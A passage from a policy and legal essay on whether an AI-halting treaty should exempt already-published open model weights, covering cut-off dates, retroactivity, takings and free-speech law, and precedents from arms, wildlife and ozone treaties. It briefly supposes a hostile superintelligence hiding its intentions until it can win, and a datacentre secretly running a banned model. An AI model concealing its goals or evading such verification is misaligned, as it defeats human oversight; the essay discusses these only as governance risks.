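| Cut-off for publication | Leading open-weight model it would exempt |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| End of April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro (tied) |
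| End of July 2026 | Kimi K3 |
| End of September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

A future deadline also gives developers a reason to publish before it. Suppose a treaty signed in January will exempt whatever is public on 1 July. A company planning to release an open model might skip some safety testing to get it out in time. A company that had meant to keep a model closed might publish it to win users while it still could. Governments might encourage this, since each would want the exempted models to come from its own country.

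The US assault weapons ban of 1994 exempted guns that people already owned, and manufacturers sharply increased production in the months before it passed. Exempting model weights that are already public could cause a similar rush to publish before the cut-off. The problem would probably be worse for AI, because a developer with a finished model only has to upload it once, while a gun maker has to build each extra rifle.

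Recent events do not settle how AI companies would behave before a cut-off. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, and that a major US lab resumed publishing them in the same few weeks. But the lab faced no deadline, and other developers had been releasing models rapidly all year.

Drafters could backdate the cut-off so that developers gain nothing by rushing to publish weights. If governments announced negotiations on 1 March and later agreed to exempt only weights that were public on that day, weights published in April would not be exempt. This would work only if developers believed from the start that negotiators would keep the early date.

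Backdating the cut-off can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a treaty concluded this month used 1 July 2026 as its cut-off, K3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and K3.1 Pro would all count as new models. Companies that had lawfully built products on them would lose the exemption, and treaty members would be trying to control weights already on private drives around the world. Backdating would also do little to deter someone who publishes for political reasons and does not care whether businesses can use the model afterwards.

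Under an interim freeze, governments would agree when talks opened to stop publication of models above some size until the treaty took effect or the talks failed. This would keep the stock of public weights from growing, which a backdated cut-off cannot do. But it would impose a large part of the treaty's burden before anyone had agreed to the treaty, and if negotiations were as slow as START's, the freeze would last a decade. States outside the talks could keep publishing. Governments would also have to start the freeze on the day they announced it, or they would set off the rush to publish that they were trying to prevent.

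The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to register their large chip clusters, and Article V forbids them to split up or hide clusters to escape the requirement. A similar rule for weights could forbid states to permit the release of a closed model in order to exempt it. That purpose would be difficult to prove, so a fixed early date or a freeze would be easier to apply.

### Whether to wait for a first serious harm

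All of this assumes that governments want to act soon. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against an early ban on open weights in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He doubts that open weights can last in the long run but would wait for events to show that they can't.

The argument is mainly political. Alexander thinks the public resists measures to prevent a disaster and then overreacts after one happens, as with the September 11 attacks and COVID. Campaigning for early action is therefore hard, and worth it only where the first warning would come too late. A hostile superintelligence meets that condition because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking might cause billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't meet the condition because governments would respond long before the internet collapsed.

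Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and AI would presumably make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would therefore frighten governments into acting before a large one became possible. Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before large ones become possible, but expects hacking to attract enough attention anyway.

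Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a general halt has to come before developers train a dangerous one. AI chips also spread more widely during a delay, which makes later monitoring harder. Özcan and colleagues prefer case-by-case decisions on publication to a general halt, but they also warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

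The two sides agree more than they seem to. Alexander exempts superintelligence from the advice to wait, and accepts otherwise good policies that restrict open weights as a side effect. The MIRI draft might qualify. They disagree mainly about measures that target open weights because of crime or terrorism. Alexander explains why governments would ban open weights after a disaster, but not what the ban would do about weights already published, including those of the model that caused the disaster.

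Waiting would enlarge that stock fairly predictably. Suppose criminals use an open model to cause a serious harm in January, a treaty sets its cut-off twelve months later, and open models stay three months behind closed ones. The best exempt model would then match the closed models of October, making it nine months more advanced than anything on sale when the harm occurred and a year ahead of the best open model at that time. A creation-date test would also exempt the closed models of the following January, including any that companies had not yet released.

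Alexander puts the lag at about six months and also relies on it for protection against an AI takeover. If the closed models were aligned and the open ones dangerous, the closed models could use that time to warn people and work out a strategy. Raschka's figures suggest the lag is often shorter. The best public closed models had reached K3's level 95 days before its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro's level only 64 days before its release. Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. If tests on a closed model revealed a dangerous ability, governments might have as little as two months to agree on a freeze before an open model had that ability too.

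## Whether new rules may lawfully reach old releases

A statute passed in 2028 would be retroactive if it fined DeepSeek for uploading V3 in 2024. If it instead required Hugging Face to close V3's download page by 1 July 2028 and fined it for each day the page stayed up after that, Hugging Face would be penalized only for what it did under the new law. Lawyers call this kind of conduct a continuing act. Keeping, hosting and serving a copy are all continuing acts, whereas an upload or a training run has a definite end.

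A rule that applies only to future conduct can still conflict with protections for property and speech. Most of the relevant cases are American, but they matter elsewhere because Hugging Face is an American company and the MIRI draft makes the United States one of its two leading parties.

### What a treaty can require of states

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, contains the general rules on treaties. By February 2026, 118 states had ratified it. The United States has not, but it accepts much of the convention as customary law. Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that state. However, the parties can make a treaty retroactive if they show that they intend to.

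An AI treaty would rarely need to apply retroactively to reach old releases. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, explained in its 1966 commentary that a treaty covers a situation that began before it entered into force and continues afterward. Suppose China joined a treaty that banned hosting large models. China would breach it by letting the download page for DeepSeek's V3 stay open after the treaty's deadline, but not by having let DeepSeek publish the model in 2024.

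In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission added that an act does not continue merely because its effects do. By the same logic, DeepSeek's hosting of V3 on its own page is a continuing act, but the copies that others downloaded from it are effects of a completed upload. The survival of mirrors is therefore a weak reason to treat DeepSeek as still publishing V3. Other people operate the mirrors, so a treaty meant to cover them has to oblige states to act against those operators.

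A backdated cut-off is not retroactive in this sense either, if the duties begin later. The early date only determines which models count as old or new. Article 28 does not address the date's unfairness to companies that relied on a model in the meantime.

### Criminal penalties

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not a crime under national or international law when they committed it. It also forbids imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. States cannot suspend the article even in an emergency. The United States has ratified the covenant. China has signed but not ratified it, though Article 12 of China's criminal law contains a similar rule.

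The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing *ex post facto* laws, which punish people retroactively. Since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court has applied this ban only to punishment. Congress has more freedom to make civil rules retroactive, though courts presume that it did not mean to unless the statute is clear.

Under these rules, a court could not impose the Sanders–Casar bill's 20-year sentence on someone for deploying a model before the bill passed. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person deployed a model after that.

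The same protection applies to past training. If a company lawfully fine-tuned V3 with 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026, a later statute could not make that run a crime. But it could forbid the company to use the resulting model, or count the old run toward a cap on future training, because any penalty would then be for something the company did later.

A possession ban could also apply to holders who do not know they are breaking it, such as a university with a forgotten backup of V3. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because nothing had alerted her to the duty to register. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by punishing only knowing possession and giving holders a few months to delete their copies.

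### Goods that people already owned

Sig Samuels of Georgia kept about $400 worth of whisky, wine and beer at home. He had bought most of it before 1907 and lawfully imported the rest from Florida before 1915. In 1917 Georgia banned possession of alcohol, even at home, and in 1922 a deputy sheriff seized the whole stock.

In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), Chief Justice Taft wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Georgia's ban on possessing liquor was not *ex post facto*, because it punished people for continuing to possess the liquor after the law took effect. On the property question, he reasoned that a state with the power to suppress the liquor trade could also forbid private stocks, since other people might get hold of them. Georgia owed no compensation, because people who stored liquor had known for years that legislatures might restrict it, and earlier laws had already removed most of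 its value as property.

Taft's point about other people getting hold of the goods is stronger for weights, because a bottle can be given away only once, while one person with V3 could give copies to any number of people and still have it. His point about warning is weaker, because someone who downloaded V3 in December 2024 had far less reason to expect a ban than a Georgian with liquor in his cellar in 1917.

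Justice Butler dissented. Samuels had never sold liquor, and Butler saw no real connection between destroying a private supply and suppressing the trade. A hobbyist who ran V3 only at home could make the same argument, and it would be more persuasive if the law banned private copies but let large companies keep serving the model.

People who acquire something after the legislature has banned it but before the ban takes effect have a much weaker case. In *Barbour v. Georgia* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a ban does not deprive them of property without due process. If the date of acquisition is unknown, courts are to presume that it fell in that interval. Applied to model weights, the ruling would leave little legal protection for people who rushed to download a model once a ban had passed. The presumption would help prosecutors, because anyone can change the date on a file.

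Courts still reason this way about guns. In 2022 Rhode Island banned magazines that hold more than ten rounds, including those people already owned, and gave owners 180 days to alter them, sell them to a dealer or someone out of state, or hand them in. The federal appeals court for the region refused to block the law in *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024). It saw nothing unlawfully retroactive in penalizing possession after the deadline, and it thought the owners were unlikely to win compensation, partly because they could alter or sell the magazines. The ruling came at a preliminary stage, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

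A holder of V3 would have no comparable alternatives. They could not alter the weights to comply unless the statute defined a lawful version, and under a widely adopted treaty there might be nowhere to send the weights lawfully. But most people would lose very little by deleting a file that was free to download.

### When governments must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes two tests for rules that reduce the value of property without seizing it. A rule that removes all economically beneficial use can count as a taking automatically. For other rules, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner invested based on reasonable expectations, and whether the rule resembles a classic seizure of property.

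DeepSeek would have little to claim for V3. According to Musser, only trade secret law protects model weights as intellectual property in the United States, because a mathematical process produces them rather than a human author. A trade secret ends when its owner discloses it to the public, so DeepSeek gave up that protection by publishing the weights.

A business that had built a product on V3 could argue that the ban harmed its investment. But it would keep its machines and customers, and it could switch to a permitted model. An order to surrender the drives would be more expensive for the government, because the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that physically taking movable goods requires payment, just as taking land does. Legislators can avoid that requirement by ordering people to delete the files and letting them keep the hardware.

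Developers of closed models would have the strongest claims. Anthropic's weights for Claude Fable 5 are still secret, so an order to destroy them might remove the whole value of a trade secret. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but courts have not settled whether the automatic test applies to trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a case about forcing tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, one judge in the majority thought it did and another thought it covered only land.

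Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court has less reason to strike down the entire statute. Governments may also owe nothing for takings in an emergency, and US states have had more freedom when they regulate property to protect public health. But Musser is writing about laws that force companies to disclose information, and no court has ruled on an order to delete a model.

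Legislatures can also compensate owners when no court would require it, as Britain did when it banned most handguns in 1997. Compensation would work badly for open weights, because a person could download V3, delete it for a payment, and download it again from a mirror.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block speech before it is published. A treaty would not remove that protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government cannot use an international agreement to escape constitutional limits. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

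No court has settled whether weights count as speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. As Lawfare recounts, a federal district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. Programmers write source code in a language that other people can read, but nobody can read V3's 671 billion weights that way.

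Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* relies on this difference. It argues that a limit on transferring dangerous weights concerns what the weights do, since they generally express nothing, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models have a claim to count as pure speech because they are models of expressive activity, in which case the government would have to meet the most demanding constitutional test.

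Some writers start from a model's outputs instead. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on the public's right to receive information. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a chatbot's answers are not anyone's protected speech, but he accepts that a weaker form of First Amendment review applies when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

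The right to receive information is especially relevant to V3, because a Chinese company made it. Foreign companies acting abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but their American audience does. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about the magazine *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it.

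If weights are speech, a ban on keeping them at home would be harder to defend than the liquor ban in *Samuels*, since liquor carries no message. The Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish a person for having obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed a ban on possessing child pornography, in part because the ban would encourage people to destroy existing copies. A government would presumably have to show that private copies of a model caused comparably serious harm. That would be difficult for V3 and easier for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

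Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. This seems prudent. The protections would slow a regulator somewhat, but without them a court might strike down the system after other countries had come to depend on it.

The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. For weights, they would mean that:

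- the regulator has to decide by a short, fixed deadline;
- a developer who is refused can get a prompt decision from a court;
- the government has the burden of justifying the refusal.

Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence for reasons of their own. Even small permit schemes can fail in court. In *Cozy Inn, Incorporated v. City of Salina, Kansas* (2026), the Tenth Circuit upheld a judgment for a restaurant that had challenged the city's handling of its sign permit as a prior restraint.

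The MIRI draft's approval process might fail this test, because Chinese inspectors could block a US company's medium-sized training run on V3. If training or publishing the new weights counted as speech, a US court would probably object to a foreign official's veto that it could not review.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines such constraints. Scher, who worked on the MIRI draft, supervised the project. Research papers are the clearest case because they are undoubtedly speech, so an American court would be more likely to protect DeepSeek's technical report than the model it describes.

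### Suppressing what is already public

In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared online. It defeated the scrambling that film studios used to stop people from copying DVDs. An industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, sued the people who had posted it, including Andrew Bunner, for revealing a trade secret. The industry's lawyers had already sent 66 letters demanding that sites remove the program, and about 25 of the sites had come down. By the time of the lawsuit, the association had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries. Programmers responded by holding contests to spread the code and printing parts of it on the backs of T-shirts.

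A trial court ordered the defendants to stop posting the program. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court assumed that trade secret law justified the order and held that it did not violate free speech. The court called its decision "quite limited", as the law centre Stanford CIS (2003) pointed out, and sent the case back to a lower court to check that assumption.

In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal overturned an order against posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Hundreds of sites had posted it before the association sued, so the court found that there was probably no secret left to protect. The association had also not shown that further posting would do any more harm. The court therefore held that the order restricted more speech than necessary and was an unlawful prior restraint.

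V3 is at least as public as DeCSS was, so a platform fighting a hosting ban would cite this ruling. But the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction under trade secret law, which protects information only while it is secret. A treaty would have a different aim, such as making a dangerous model harder to obtain, which a government could still pursue after the weights were public.

A second case about the same program favours the government. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* in New York under a 1998 federal statute that bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. The magazine argued that an order would be pointless because DeCSS was already widely available. The trial judge replied that accepting this argument would reward people for spreading the program, and ordered the magazine to stop posting or linking to it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal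 appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld the order because the order targeted what the program did.

A law against hosting weights would be closer to that statute than to trade secret law. Its drafters should therefore write it as a limit on a dangerous tool, and collect evidence that closing download pages would still reduce harm. That evidence might be easier to find for V3 than for DeCSS, because V3's 688 gigabytes are harder to copy and share than a program short enough to print on a T-shirt.

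US secrecy rules are more cautious about restricting information that has already been released. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an agency reclassify a document it has declassified and released only if it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The agency's head must also find that reclassification is necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. No later president appears to have replaced the order.

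Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, information is "reasonably recoverable" only if the agency knows most of the holders, can contact them, and can get back every form of the information. V3 would clearly fail this test. Kimi K3 might have passed while only Moonshot AI's partners had copies, but not after its public release.

The order treats leaks differently. Unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so a document can stay classified after a newspaper has printed it. A treaty could apply the same principle to distinguish leaked weights from deliberately published ones.

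The order does not govern V3, because it covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. The Constitution does not require the recoverability test either, so Congress could reject it for AI. But the test is useful evidence of how a government with strong reasons for secrecy has chosen to treat copies it cannot recover.

### What an open licence protects

DeepSeek's licence for the original V3 is irrevocable. Even if DeepSeek changed its mind or the Chinese government told it to withdraw the model, people who had followed the licence could keep using their copies without fear of a copyright claim from the company. A treaty therefore cannot rely on publishers to recall old models by cancelling their licences.

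DeepSeek's licence for V3 does not bind legislatures, because a company cannot promise that the law will stay the same. The US Constitution restricts state laws that impair contracts, but this clause does not apply to Congress, and courts allow even states some room to protect the public. The licence also forbids any use that breaks applicable law, so someone who served V3 despite a later ban would violate both the licence and the statute.

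Open licences may also give users fewer rights than they appear to. If Musser is right that weights have no copyright in the United States, users there did not need DeepSeek's permission to copy V3. They would have been free to copy it because no law prohibited it, and a new statute could end that freedom.

The table below applies these rules to specific acts, mainly under US law.

| What the new law would do | Retroactive? | Main legal difficulty |
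|---|---|---|
| Punish DeepSeek for uploading V3 in 2024 | Yes | Article 15 of the covenant and the US Constitution bar criminal punishment |
| Punish a training run completed before the law | Yes | Same as above |
| Close V3's download pages and mirrors | No | Free speech, especially if the government cannot show that closure still reduces harm |
| Ban private copies of V3 | No, if it punishes only possession after a deadline | Free speech at home; people unaware that they have a copy |
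| Stop companies from serving V3 | No | Users' right to receive information; weak claims for lost investment |
| Require a licence to train V3 further | No | If weights are speech, the need for clear standards, fast decisions and court review |
| Suppress DeepSeek's technical report | No, if it covers only later distribution | The report is clearly speech and already public |
| Destroy a closed model's weights | No | Possible compensation for a trade secret |

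## Exempting weights that are already public

A very short clause could exempt the old models on an agreed list, including DeepSeek-V3, from a treaty's limits unless someone trains them further. People could then keep, share and run V3, and sell access to it, as they do now. The MIRI draft has much the same effect, though it creates no right to do these things.

### What holders and governments gain

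A hospital might use V3 on its own machines to summarise patients' notes. A ban on possession would force it to replace the model or break the law, even though it isn't trying to build superintelligence. An exemption would spare the hospital that choice and protect students and hobbyists who have a copy and may never hear about the treaty.

An exemption would also save inspectors time. Scher and colleagues think limits on training are practical to verify because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Finding copies of V3 would mean searching ordinary hard drives, which would leave inspectors less time to look for hidden datacentres.

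Governments would give up less by joining a treaty that exempted weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could help persuade reluctant states. Exempt weights would add to that offer, since a country with no leading AI company could run Kimi K3 in its own datacentres instead of depending on an American or Chinese service. China has a further reason to want an exemption. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban on weights that are already public would mainly affect Chinese companies' products.

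Many American companies would also oppose a ban. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI, as Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic did not sign but said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. These companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Alexander gives a reason that matters more to users: only open weights let a person own an AI outright, whereas a company can change the terms of a service or withdraw it.

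### Stopping new development without banning old models

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for a halt to frontier development and argues that this does not require a ban on open models or datacentres. Its author is most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build more capable AIs until nobody can contain the result. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

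danielms gives two reasons why current open models can wait. They are not intelligent enough to improve themselves, and cannot work alone for long enough. The smaller labs that might use them for this purpose also lack the necessary computing power. Meanwhile, the models that leading companies keep for internal use are far ahead in AI research, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening.

That last claim can be consistent with Raschka's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only two or three months in some cases. Raschka compared open models with closed models on public sale, which can be well behind those the companies use internally.

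The point about computing power would hold for as long as a treaty controlled large chip clusters, but the point about intelligence is true only of current models, so negotiators would have to recheck it for newer ones.

danielms's argument also does not show that open-weight developers could carry on as before. If the closed labs stopped in January, Moonshot AI might catch up with their public models by spring, and its next model would then *be* the frontier. A halt would have to cover that model too. The argument therefore supports an exemption for existing weights better than it supports one for open models in general.

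When OpenAI planned in 2016 to publish its work, Alexander and other critics feared that anyone with an open model could become a frontier lab. Alexander now thinks that such a person could use the model but would lack the computing power to improve on it. That claim is too strong for a company with a few thousand chips, since DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with a fraction of the computation used to train V3. Exempting V3 is therefore much safer if the treaty separately limits further training.

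### What earlier treaties left alone

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, but exempts some old ones. Under Article III, a member doesn't have to declare weapons that were buried on its territory before 1977 "and which remain buried", or weapons dumped at sea before 1985 (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, *Article III*). Article IV makes the same exception to the duty to destroy chemical weapons.

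Governments signed the convention years after both dates, so nobody could qualify by burying or dumping weapons at the last minute. Buried weapons are also exempt only while they "remain buried". A government that digs up an old shell loses the exemption for it, much as a company could lose the exemption for V3 by training it further.

The exemption let members concentrate on the stockpiles they could reach, and by July 2023 they had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But the exempt weapons still posed a risk. Zanders warned in *Sea-Dumped CW and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that expanding economic activity was disturbing once-remote dump sites, making human contact with the munitions more likely.

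The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempted nuclear-weapon states, which Article IX defines as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and every other member had to agree not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty set no limit on the five states' arsenals. Article VI obliged members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but set no deadline, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

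India refused to join, partly because it considered this division unfair. Exempting open weights would cause less resentment of this kind, because India can download V3 as easily as the United States can. But exempting all models *created* before a treaty would also exempt closed ones, which only their owners could use freely.

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, requires permits to move listed animals and plants, or products made from them, across borders. Article VII waives most of these requirements for a specimen acquired before the convention applied to it, but the owner must first satisfy the exporting country's authorities about the date and get a certificate from them.

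Traders can abuse exemptions that depend on age. In 2018 the campaign group Avaaz bought 109 pieces of ivory in ten European countries and had researchers at Oxford date them. About three-quarters came from after 1947, the EU's cut-off for antiques, and a fifth came from elephants killed after the 1989 decision to ban the international ivory trade. Old weights are easier to check than old ivory if the file has not changed. A hash recorded in 2026 proves that the file existed by then, because in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash.

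The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and import of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. It does not require owners to scrap refrigerators or insulating foam that already contain them. Rich countries had to end nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, but the old equipment kept leaking. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the gas still in this equipment could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. If nobody captured the gas, it would also warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

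These leaks also made cheating harder to notice. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Leaks from old foam could not explain the rise, and other scientists later traced much of it to eastern China. Montzka's team could tell that something was wrong only because they had estimates of how much the old equipment should be leaking.

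An AI treaty would have a similar difficulty if a datacentre said it was running V3 but was secretly running a new, illegal model. This would be easier to check with public weights than with closed ones, because inspectors wouldn't need access to anyone's trade secrets. They could take a sample of the questions the datacentre had answered, run them on their own copy of V3 and compare the results. Differences in chips and software would prevent a perfect match, but a different model should still stand out.

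### Old weights do not wear out

All four treaties concern physical things, which are costly to make and usually deteriorate. Buried shells corrode, and the stock of CFCs shrinks as equipment leaks or is scrapped. If 3% of the gas escaped each year, half would be gone in about 23 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lighter rules for munitions made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too far to use.

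V3 will work as well in 2046 as it does today if someone keeps a good copy and software that can run it. There could be far more copies by then. An exemption for ivory covers particular tusks, and nobody can make more of the same age. A drafter can't usefully limit an exemption for V3 to the copies that existed on a certain date, because a copy made the next day would be identical. In practice, exempting a model allows any number of new copies, unless the treaty also restricts distribution.

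Models do lose value when better ones replace them. Few people would choose V3 over Kimi K3.1 Pro today if they had the hardware for both. But a successful halt would slow or stop this replacement. The best exempt models would stay close to the best models anyone could lawfully use, perhaps for decades, and businesses would have good reason to keep investing in them. Old CFC refrigerators, by contrast, had to compete with new refrigerators that used permitted gases.

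### The European Union's later deadline

The EU's AI Act exempts older models only temporarily. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include language models, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, companies that put such a model on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing several of the Act's other deadlines, but not this one.

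These companies must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also provide technical documents, though the Act waives that duty for many open-source models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not require them to retrain an old model where that is impossible. DeepSeek could therefore make V3 comply with the Act mainly by publishing paperwork, without changing the weights.

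These duties fall on a model's provider, so they have little effect on copies of a model whose provider has closed down or ignores the EU. The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. DeepSeek could obey by taking down its own page and ending its service in Europe, but it couldn't retrieve other people's copies. The EU's approach suits a treaty meant to improve information about old models, but it would not be enough to remove those models from circulation.

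### The US export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule created the first US export controls on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about thirty times the number used to train V3.

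The new control did not cover weights that were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The Commerce Department exempted them because it judged that the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks at that time, but it left open the possibility of changing its position.

This exemption was broader than a grandfather clause because it had no cut-off date, so it also covered future releases. A US company might have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one customer in India, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes security guidelines that required operators of approved datacentres to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines. But the guidelines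 end with a statement that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

The administration exempted published weights, perhaps to avoid a fight over free speech or to protect American open models. A treaty meant to halt AI development could not copy this exemption, because a developer could then escape the treaty's limits on sharing a model by publishing the weights.

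The rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of it was due to apply, the Trump administration began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The government has since used export controls against particular closed models, including the two that Anthropic had to disable in June 2026, as Khawam describes.

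### A threshold that rises with the best open model

The US rule also let developers export a closed model without a licence if it was less powerful than the best open one, however much computation its training had taken. The Commerce Department reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was freely available.

This is sensible for export controls, but it makes each restriction temporary. If a company finishes a closed model in January and an open model overtakes it in June, the closed model needs a licence for only those five months. Each restriction lasts until open models catch up, which now takes a matter of months.

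This provision had no effect when the rule came out, because the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations was higher than the training computation of any open model. The largest was probably Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. But the exemption would have covered more closed models each year as developers published stronger open ones. By now it would cover every closed model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

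A treaty with the same provision would let any publisher raise the limit for everyone. A company in a state outside the treaty could release a stronger model, and members could then lawfully build closed models up to that level. Developers inside the treaty would have a reason to welcome such releases or quietly help with them.

Drafters would also need to define "powerful", because ranking models by training computation can give a different order from ranking them by test scores. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much computation to train as V3, but V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

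A treaty can avoid most of these problems by fixing the comparison at the cut-off date. It could, for example, exempt closed models no more capable than the best open model available on 1 July 2026, so that later open releases would not raise the threshold.

### Full, registered or temporary exemption

A full exemption is the cheapest option to run and the easiest to explain. It also gives businesses the most confidence, but that makes the exemption harder to withdraw later. Its main weakness is that the treaty body learns nothing about who is using exempt models or for what.

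Registration would fill some of that gap. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, requires members to declare transfers of chemical weapons since 1946, but only those above one tonne of a chemical per year. An AI treaty could likewise require large operators, but not individuals, to register.

The MIRI draft would already require owners of large chip clusters to declare them. Adding a list of the exempt models that each cluster runs would take little extra work, and inspectors could check the list with the sampling method described above. If tests later showed that V3 was dangerous, the treaty body would know which companies to contact, but it still wouldn't know who was running V3 on a desktop.

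Requiring every holder to register would work badly. Many would not know about the requirement, and those who distrusted their government would see the register, perhaps rightly, as preparation for a ban. A promise in the treaty never to use the register for confiscation would probably lead more holders to register, though a later government could break it.

Registration could also come with testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce the risks of their models whether or not they publish the weights, and that any permanent US risk assessment programme should include open models. A treaty body could test old models such as V3 without anyone's help, since the weights are public, but it could not make people who already have copies replace them with a safer version.

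A temporary exemption gives people time to adjust. The US export rule had a very short one, which let goods already on their way to a foreign buyer on 15 May 2025 travel under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June. A shipment is finished once it arrives, but people can keep weights indefinitely, so drafters have to decide what happens after the exemption ends. Cloud companies could stop serving V3 on a fixed date, and platforms could close their download pages, but private copies would remain, and their owners would become offenders once the exemption ended. An expiry date therefore suits serving and hosting better than possession.

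Whether the exemption lapses or continues by default matters a great deal, because the United States or China alone could block a decision of the MIRI draft's Executive Council. If the exemption lapsed unless the council renewed it, either country could end it by blocking the renewal. If it continued until the council revoked it, either could keep it in force, even after tests had shown that a model was dangerous. As a compromise, the exemption could continue by default, but either country could suspend it for one model for a few months while experts examined the evidence.

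Frequent renewals would discourage useful investment. A hospital would hesitate to build its records system around V3 if it risked losing the right to use the model every two years. A long term, such as ten years, seems reasonable for a model as old as V3, with shorter terms for the most recent models, whose abilities are less well known.

### The floor of freely available capability

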